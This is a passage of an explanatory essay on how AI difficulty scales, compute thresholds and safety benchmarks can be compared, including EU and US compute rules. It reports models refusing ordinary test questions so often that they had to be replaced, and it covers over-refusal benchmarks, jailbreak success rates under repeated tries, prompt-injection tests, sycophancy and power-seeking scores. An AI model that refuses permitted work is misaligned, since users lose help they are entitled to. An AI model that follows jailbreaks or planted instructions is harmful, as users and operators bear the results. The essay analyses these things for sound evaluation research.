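Other researchers have tried to give the levels of a difficulty scale a meaning that doesn't depend on which AI models exist. In the ADeLe method of Zhou and colleagues, a language model grades each test question on 18 written rubrics. These cover fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as the volume of material. Levels run from 0, for a question that makes no demand of that kind, to 5 and above. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

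Zhou and colleagues graded 16,108 questions on scales of demand and tested 15 language models on them. They measured each model's ability on a scale by how its success fell as the demand rose, so adding a sixteenth model would not change the scores of the others. Splitting a benchmark cannot change a question's level either, though it could affect an average across benchmarks. The levels also predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learn directly from the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

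The rubrics are less convincing as a measure of how far apart two difficulty levels are. A follow-up paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), describes them as ratio scales on which doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success, the left side of METR's formula. Taken literally, this can't hold along a whole curve. Halving positive log-odds leaves them positive, so a model that usually succeeds on easy questions would never fall below 50% success, however hard the questions became.

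Romero and colleagues try to give the levels a firmer basis by tying them to the share p of the world's population that could answer a question:

level = −log_B p

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. At level 0, everyone succeeds. Changing the base only multiplies all the levels by a constant. But if reasoning had a base of 10 and knowledge a base of 3, level 3 would mean one person in 1,000 for reasoning and one in 27 for knowledge. Romero and colleagues therefore estimate the base for each scale to convert the scales to common levels. After this adjustment, current AI models stood higher relative to people on knowledge than on the other dimensions.

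The new formula also sets the zero point differently from an older rule of thumb, log_B(√B/p). The older rule puts every question half a level higher, so the two questions at levels 1 and 3 would be at 1.5 and 3.5. The harder question's level is three times the easier one's under the new formula, but about 2.3 times under the old rule. Differences between levels are the same under both.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. The data come from school assessments such as PISA and from other groups of test-takers, and Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They checked this procedure by using a subgroup's results to predict the full sample's, and the best versions had low errors. This is encouraging, but extrapolating from 15-year-olds who took one test to all of humanity is a much larger step than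 extrapolating from a subgroup to everyone who took a school test.

### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, goes further and defines difficulty without using anyone's success rate. His test shows a model the start of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and asks for the next terms. The rule here is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. To measure the difficulty, he looks for the cheapest hint that allows a small language model, the reference machine, to continue the sequence correctly. The difficulty is

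bits in the hint + log₂(number of tokens the reference machine needs)

The less probable a hint is under the reference machine, given the sequence, the more bits it adds to the difficulty. If the machine assigns a hint a probability of 1 in 2^40 and then needs 256 tokens to work out the answer, the difficulty is 40 + log2(256) = 48 bits. Each additional bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the solution, anywhere on the scale. The result is only an upper bound, because an undiscovered hint may give a lower total.

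With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of the 151 generated sequences passed all the checks. Twelve language models attempted them, and the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the difficulty measure ordered them well. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. These abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten models with both scores.

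Hernández-Orallo then checked whether the bits form a ratio scale. If they do, switching to another reference machine should multiply all abilities by the same factor without adding a constant. The theory allows an added constant, because the standard result for such complexity measures guarantees only that two machines agree to within a fixed number of bits.

Straight lines fitted to the twelve models' abilities for each pair of the three reference machines had intercepts of +7, +1 and −3 bits. All three were statistically compatible with 0, and forcing the lines through 0 hardly worsened the fit. Abilities with the weaker Qwen3-8B as the reference were about 1.46 times those with Qwen3-14B. A bit therefore has a different size on each machine, and anyone who changes the reference machine has to convert any threshold by the corresponding factor.

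This is weak evidence for a ratio scale. Each line has only twelve points, and two of them are from very weak models with abilities near 0 on every machine, which helps keep the line close to the origin. Without those two, the intervals around the intercepts are wider but still include 0. The fitting procedure also adds artificial data points that assume complete success at a difficulty of 0, which may make the zeros agree more closely. Some abilities are also extrapolations, because the hardest sequence that Qwen3-8B could certify has a difficulty of 190 bits, where the fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, is still about two thirds.

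The test consists entirely of sequences, is in English and is biased towards Western culture, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model is good at longer practical tasks. Refusals count as failures, and three of Anthropic's models refused so often that Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused questions to another model. He has not yet tested how ability in bits relates to the amount of computation used to train or run a model.

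## What happens when compute is counted in other units?

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. Its scale is less arbitrary than those for ability or difficulty, because zero means no operations and only the size of the unit is a matter of choice. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

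A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations, so the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also 10^10 petaFLOP. Engineers often count in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP, so the threshold is about 115,700 petaflop/s-days. A model that took 2×10^25 FLOP is at twice the threshold in all three units. As with task length, changing units doesn't affect whether a model exceeds the threshold, provided the threshold is converted along with the data.

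FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure a computer's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, names both as key metrics, but converting one into the other requires knowing how long the computer runs. At a steady 10^18 operations a second, a cluster of chips reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days, and a cluster half as fast reaches it in twice the time.

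### Adding compute to other components

Suppose model A took 3×10^25 FLOP to train and complies with 10% of harmful requests, while model B took 2×10^25 FLOP and complies with 40%. The score is the sum of the two components.

| How compute is written | Model A | Model B | Looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of 10^25 FLOP | 3 + 10 = 13 | 2 + 40 = 42 | B |
| Petaflop/s-days | 347,222 + 10 = 347,232 | 231,481 + 40 = 231,521 | A |
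| Base-10 logarithm of FLOP | 25.5 + 10 = 35.5 | 25.3 + 40 = 65.3 | B |

The unit acts as a weight, as it did with hours and minutes, but the numbers are more extreme. If compute is counted in petaflop/s-days, going from 0% to 100% compliance adds only as much to the score as 100 petaflop/s-days of compute, which is less than a thousandth of the legal threshold, so the score in effect measures compute alone.

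When a score uses the logarithm of compute, changing the unit adds the same constant to every model's score, so the ranking stays the same. But the base of the logarithm affects how much weight compute gets relative to the other measures. A tenfold lead in compute is worth 1 point in base 10 and 3.3 points in base 2. If one model has ten times the compute of another but complies with 2 percentage points fewer requests, a score that adds the two measures rates it safer in base 10 and riskier in base 2.

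Ratios of logarithms depend on the unit of compute. The base-10 logarithms of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP are 26 and 25, so the larger model is 4% ahead. In petaFLOP they are 11 and 10, so it is 10% ahead. In units of 10^25 FLOP they are 1 and 0, and the ratio is undefined. This matters when an aggregate score divides each model's logarithm by the highest one or multiplies it by another component. Suppose the larger model complies with 20% of requests and the smaller one with 21%. Multiplying each logarithm by the compliance percentage gives 520 and 525 in FLOP, but 220 and 210 in petaFLOP, so changing the unit reverses the models' order.

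### Multiplying compute by autonomy and reach

Multiplying by compute itself, without the logarithm, is safe for orderings, as with the geometric mean. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score of this kind for AI systems that developers use internally. It borrows from banking rules, under which riskier assets oblige a bank to hold more capital. The score is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

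ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it could affect if it were misaligned. A and R each run from 0 to 1. The developer of a model with a higher score must spend more on testing and audits and accept tighter controls, such as isolating the model from the network.

In Mehta's worked example, a hypothetical Model X has a C of 3×10^26 FLOP, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, whose product is 3.15×10^25 "weighted FLOP". But its developer disclosed only part of what the model can access, so Mehta uses the upper end of the plausible ranges, with A at 0.85 and R at 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4×10^25, above the illustrative top-tier threshold of 5×10^25. Converting both the score and the threshold to petaFLOP would leave Model X in the top tier.

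The other two factors, A and R, cause more problems than the unit of compute because Mehta defines them relative to the frontier. A is 1 for the most autonomous system observed so far, and R is 1 for the most widely deployed model. If another developer builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's A drops from 0.85 to 0.425 and its score drops to 3.2×10^25, so it leaves the top tier although nothing about it has changed. The existing models keep their order because their scores all halve, but someone would have to halve the top tier's threshold to keep the same models in that tier.

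Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for a system that monitors the whole sector, but it is hard to reconcile with the proposal to tighten controls when the major labs' combined ECAR rises quickly. Suppose three labs each have a model with a C of 10^26 and an R of 0.5, and the models' autonomy scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.8. Their combined ECAR is 1.3×10^26. If the leading model becomes twice as autonomous, re-anchoring changes the autonomy scores to 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The combined ECAR then falls by 31%, to 9×10^25, even though the sector has become more dangerous. Mehta's trigger also includes dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends, which might still detect the increase. A simpler remedy would be to measure autonomy against a fixed reference system and let scores exceed 1.

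A product also gives a score near zero to a very capable model in a sealed test environment, because its reach is near zero. Reach can grow quickly once someone connects the model to other systems, so Mehta sets a small floor on R for models above a capability threshold. The floor is sensible, but it can cause rankings to reverse when the frontier moves. Suppose model S has a C of 10^27 and an R at the floor of 0.01, while model T has a C of 10^26 and an R of 0.15. Both have an A of 0.5, so S scores 5×10^24 and T scores 7.5×10^24. If the most widely deployed model then doubles its reach, T's R falls to 0.075 and its score to 3.75×10^24, while S stays at the floor. S now ranks above T even though neither model has changed.

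The calculation also requires autonomy to be measured on a ratio scale. An evaluator arrives at 0.70 by judging a model's tools, memory and permissions. If such judgements only rank models, the product has the same weakness as multiplied severity ratings.

### Coefficients and exponents

Researchers often describe how a result changes with compute by a power law, such as

error = k × C^(−α)

The exponent α has no unit. If it is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, whatever unit C is in. The coefficient k depends on the unit of C because it is the error that the formula predicts at one unit of compute. If a model with 10^25 FLOP gets 20% of a test wrong, k is about 6,325% when C is in FLOP and 200% when C is in petaFLOP.

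Comparing coefficients from different papers is therefore risky. Even in a common unit, the comparison means little if the exponents differ. Suppose a second family of models has an exponent of 0.2 and an error of 15% at 10^25 FLOP. Its coefficient is 1,500,000 in FLOP, far above the first family's 6,325. In units of 10^25 FLOP, its coefficient is 15 and the first family's is 20. The order reverses because the two curves cross and each coefficient is the fitted error at one unit of compute, so changing the unit can move the comparison to the other side of the crossing. Whichever unit is used, the second family makes fewer errors at 10^25 FLOP.

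### Eight bits or sixteen

So far, we have treated all operations as the same. But computers can work with numbers of different precision, and many AI chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

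The guidelines allow two ways of estimating the total. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, for a total of about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. If the same chips had run 8-bit operations at twice the peak speed for the same number of hours, the total would have been about 1.3×10^24.

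US export controls on AI chips account for precision by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the operation. The result is called total processing performance. A chip that can perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones scores 16,000 either way. A manufacturer therefore can't move a chip across the legal limit by quoting its speed at another precision.

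It would be tempting to weight training totals by bit length too. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the threshold is for. The guidelines' other method estimates the compute for a standard large language model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Precision doesn't appear in this formula. A developer who trains the same model on the same data performs the same number of operations with 8 bits as with 16, but finishes sooner.

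| Switching from 16 to 8 bits with | Raw count | Count weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|
| the same model and data | unchanged | halved |
| the same chips and running time | doubled | unchanged |

The raw count suits a threshold used as a proxy for a model's capabilities, provided the 8-bit version is about as capable as the 16-bit one. In that case, weighting by bits would let a developer halve a model's official size with little loss of capability. The weighted count suits a rule about hardware, such as an export control. Neither count is invariant in both rows, so regulators have to choose between them.

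The formula also shows that training compute is itself a composite. It multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data, so a large amount of one compensates for a small amount of the other. The Commission considers it an advantage that one number combines the two. Among the models that the Commission used to set its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3×10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

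### Physical and effective compute

The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, because researchers find better architectures, data and training methods. Effective compute is meant to account for this by multiplying physical compute by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved since a base year. If they improve threefold a year, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 counts as 9×10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms.

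Estimates of that yearly factor run from about 3 to about 60. Over two years, 10^25 FLOP would become between 9×10^25 and 3.6×10^28, a 400-fold range. The estimates do not all measure the same thing. Some researchers compare how accurately models from different years predict text with a given amount of compute. Others measure how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's benchmark results, such as its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

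Changing the base year is only a conversion if one factor applies to all models. Moving it from 2024 to 2025 divides every model's effective compute by the same number, and thresholds can be divided by that number too. Changing the estimated rate of progress is not a conversion, because it affects newer models more than older ones. Suppose the base year is 2024, and one model was trained with 2×10^26 FLOP in 2024 and another with 10^25 in 2026. At a factor of 3 a year, the newer model has 9×10^25 effective FLOP and ranks below the older one. At a factor of 60, it has 180 times as much as the older one. The two are equal at a factor of about 4.5, which is well within the range of the estimates.

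The same uncertainty affects how much physical compute a fixed amount of effective compute corresponds to. If legislators had set a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP in 2024 terms, a model trained in 2026 would reach it with 1.1×10^24 physical FLOP under the slow estimate and 2.8×10^21 under the fast one. The second figure is far below the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

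A common yearly factor also ignores differences between developers. Developers with secret improvements get more out of each operation than the factor implies, and those with outdated methods get less. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) considers effective compute a better proxy for risk than physical compute but much harder to measure. That seems a good reason to keep effective compute out of the legal definition but use it when deciding whether to revise the threshold.

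### What the laws count

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The non-binding guidelines draw the boundary as follows.

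| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not have to be counted |
|---|---|
| All training that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a parent model from which this one is distilled |
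| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Research that helps only through what people learn from it |

In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to train the larger model. If the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one took 5×10^24, excluding the larger model's training compute keeps the smaller model under the threshold, unless generating its training data used enough compute to put it over.

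The rule for synthetic data can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer spends 9×10^24 FLOP on training and 2×10^24 on generating synthetic data, and keeps 10 of every 100 samples. The total is 1.1×10^25, over the threshold. If only the compute for the kept samples counted, the total would be 9.2×10^24, under the threshold. If the developer published the data, it could leave out the generation compute and report 9×10^24 for the same model. The Commission makes this exception because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public data.

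Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A model reported at 7.7×10^24 FLOP or less is under the threshold even if the true figure is 30% higher, and one reported at more than about 1.4×10^25 FLOP is over it even if the true figure is 30% lower. A model reported between those two figures could be on either side. This range is far narrower than the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training took. This ratio has no unit, and it would stay the same if compute were counted by bits, provided both developers used the same precision. But if the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. If the original training took 6×10^25 FLOP and the modification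 took 5×10^24, a modifier who knows the original figure is well under the limit of 2×10^25, while one who cannot even estimate it is over the limit of 3.3×10^24.

A threshold of one third of the original training compute may also be too high. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with far less. This is consistent with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which states that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

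The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher than the European one. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations closes a possible gap for developers who train with whole-number arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Because the counting rules also differ, dividing by ten does not exactly convert the Californian standard into the European one.

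New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a compute cost above $100 million, before amendments brought the law closer to California's. The number of operations that $100 million buys depends on the price of computing. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and $50 million the next, a model would need 2×10^26 operations to meet both conditions in the second year.

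### For and against compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an initial filter because it correlates with risk, is hard to circumvent, and can be measured before a developer builds or releases a model. Capability tests and risk estimates are closer to what regulators care about, but they come later and are harder to carry out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to verify compute without seeing trade secrets, and that a compute threshold aims regulation at the developers with the most money.

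Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so thresholds written into law are likely to fail. According to the paper, developers can get around them by distilling a model, reusing an existing one, or letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which can make it more capable without further training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours regulating compute, also warns of specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute.

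Adding the compute a model uses for its answers to its training compute would not fix the measure, because a FLOP used in answering can matter more for risk than a FLOP used in training. If an answer takes 10^16 FLOP, using a hundred times as much brings the figure to 10^18, which is one ten-millionth of a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Yet that extra compute may let the model solve a dangerous problem that it otherwise couldn't.

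Defenders and critics of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to, because Heim and Koessler do not use the threshold to decide whether a model is safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. It calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from it than capabilities are. Hooker's objection is strong against a law that treats every model below the threshold as harmless, but weaker against a filter that only decides which models to examine first. Such a filter still fails if dangerous models can easily stay below the threshold.

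The two sides also have to decide which way a threshold should move. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to build an equally dangerous model each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes recalibrating it against capability benchmarks for this reason. But Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Better algorithms and cheaper chips bring smaller developers within its scope, and models above the threshold may turn out to pose little risk.

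Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

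Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is meant to hold constant. They would have to lower it to keep catching models as dangerous as those at 10^25 FLOP were in 2023, but raise it as developers spend more if they want to catch only the most advanced models. The AI Act's wording supports the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not take this to mean a fixed level.

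Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A rule based on rank works in any unit, and a uniform adjustment for algorithmic progress would not change the order of models of the same age. But a model could drop off the list because competitors trained larger ones, even though it would be no less dangerous than before.

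## Can safety results be compared across benchmarks and model sizes?

A regulator can list the 10 to 20 models with the most training compute, but the list does not show which of them behave most safely. Finding that out requires comparing test results, often from different benchmarks and for models of very different sizes. The comparison makes sense only if the benchmarks measure the same thing and equal results represent equal risk.

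### Do the benchmarks measure one thing?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's latent ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with a valid score on every question, it used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why some abilities are correlated across models.

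One trait explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The researchers use three traits but treat only the finding that there are at least two as robust, because their statistical criteria give conflicting results on the third.

| Trait | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
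| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

A benchmark's description doesn't reliably indicate where it falls in this table. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench all test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three traits.

OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, so models score higher when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other but at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 60% and answers 70%. Averaging the two rates gives both models 65%, although A is much stricter.

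Rescaling cannot fix the conflict between OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench, because it keeps the models in the same order on each test. Models that do well on OR-Bench-Hard will still tend to do badly on HarmBench. Expressing OR-Bench-Hard in a larger unit shrinks its numbers and so reduces its influence on the combined score, but doesn't change the direction of that influence. Reversing its score does change the direction, and when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this, the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard rose from −0.18 to 0.78. With the reversed score, 25 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the models' order on the combined score with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 before.

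The reversed composite is coherent, but it measures strictness, not safety. Model A gets (90 + 60)/2 = 75, model B gets (60 + 30)/2 = 45, and a model that refuses everything gets 100. The original average gives that last model only 50. The original average cancels out strictness but still reflects how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which may be what a buyer wants to know. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights of any combined score.

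A headline number that ignores one kind of error can reward a model for not discriminating at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

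2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower than they would by giving every record the same label, although all five can partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and unsafe records labelled correctly, so giving every record the same label scores only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also compared how several benchmarks rank the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B comes first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last on the share of R-Judge's safe records it labels as safe. The rank correlation between these two measures was −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across all 18. A quarter of randomly chosen sets of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so seven models are too few to show whether two benchmarks agree.

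Two tests agreed better when they targeted the same behaviour. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. But the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the sample included only 19 models from eight developers.

### Do equal attack rates mean equal vulnerability?

Attack success rates from two tests may not be comparable, even when the tests target the same behaviour. An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two such rates is sound if both are valid measures of comparable quantities.

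One published comparison of jailbreaks fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another called GCG against the same Llama 2 model. But Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising response, while GCG had one try. If each try has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

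For a single request, a formula converts the chance of success in one try into the chance in several, without changing which of two models is more vulnerable. No such formula exists for the average over many requests. In this invented example, the first two columns show the chance that each model complies in one try.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Average, one try | Average, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
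| Model A | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% |

Model A looks more vulnerable with one try, and model B with ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they made Llama 2's responses more random. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. They also tried 160 unaltered requests 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the most successful of 17 jailbreak methods, which used about 50 tries, and 31% for unaltered requests tried once. The two studies used different judges, but most of the jailbreak method's apparent advantage over unaltered requests may come from the number of tries.

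The second condition fails if the judge, usually another AI model, makes different mistakes on different systems. The expected success rate is

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where t is the share of real successes the judge recognises and f is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But one system measures 46% and the other 60%. The figures imply t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, and t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 for the second.

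If the judge's true positive rate t and false positive rate f were the same for every system, the judge would multiply each system's true rate by t − f and add f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, true rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 18% and 26%. The systems would stay in the same order, but the second would no longer appear twice as vulnerable as the first. When t and f differ between systems, even the order can change, and the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors on each system to correct for them.

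Invalid outputs cause a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. If only 40% of a model's outputs are usable and attacks succeed in 20% of those, the success rate over the whole test could be anywhere from 8% to 68%.

The requests in a benchmark may also not be harmful. One study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for supposedly forbidden requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of these requests and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. A high success rate on such requests is therefore not evidence that a model is dangerous.

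### From failure rates to exposure

Suppose the rates are accurate and the requests are harmful. Equal rates can still lead to very different amounts of harm, because people make some requests far more often than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. They propose multiplying each failure rate by how common the request is:

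calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues estimate prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions with chatbots. Sexual content makes up 5.93% of requests there, and violence and extremism 0.79%. If a model refuses 90% of both, it gives 5,930 harmful answers involving sexual content and 790 involving violence and extremism per million total requests. They call this gap an order of magnitude, but it is closer to a factor of 7.5.

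Applying the formula to their refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku gives the following.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(The paper prints different results for the last two categories, but they don't follow from its formula.) The calculation assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse the benchmark's prompts. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, so the figures are rough.

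They write that calibration preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where calibration multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change for a total across categories. Suppose model A complies with 5% of sexual requests and 20% of violent ones, while model B complies with 10% of each. Their plain averages are 12.5% and 10%, so A looks riskier. At the WildChat prevalences, A gives about 4,500 harmful answers per million requests and B about 6,700, so B looks riskier. The second comparison has a clear meaning if one harmful answer is as bad as another, because it adds counts of the same thing.

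Weighting by prevalence alone is usually not enough, because rare requests, such as those about pathogens, would get almost no weight. Yu and colleagues therefore also multiply by severity. In their copyright example, they multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by estimates of how often people try such attacks (1% of requests), how often infringement leads to litigation (0.2%) and the typical damages ($31,591). For a service with 3.65 million requests a year, this gives expected annual damages of about $14,000. That total could be ninety times as high if the damages per case were near the top of the historical range, so severity matters far more here than a small improvement in the failure rate.

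Potential harm also depends on how many people use a model. In Yu and colleagues' test of mental-health conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt with injury. But they estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they put its platform's share of use at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5's platform. A public-health agency needs the burden estimate to decide where to act first, but the rates are the better measure for a parent comparing the two chatbots.

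The burden also depends on how severity is scaled. The researchers used expert judgments to assign four severity levels the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at the top level counts as much as ten at the lowest level above zero. If the values were equally spaced, it would count as much as three.

### Is it safety or capability?

A model may also do well on a safety benchmark because it is more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. To measure how closely the two are linked, they proceeded in three steps:

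1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and common sense, and converted each benchmark's results to z-scores.
2. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variance, and a model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, with higher results meaning safer behaviour.

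| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

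The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so the first three safety benchmarks track capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. More capable models did worse on the last safety benchmark.

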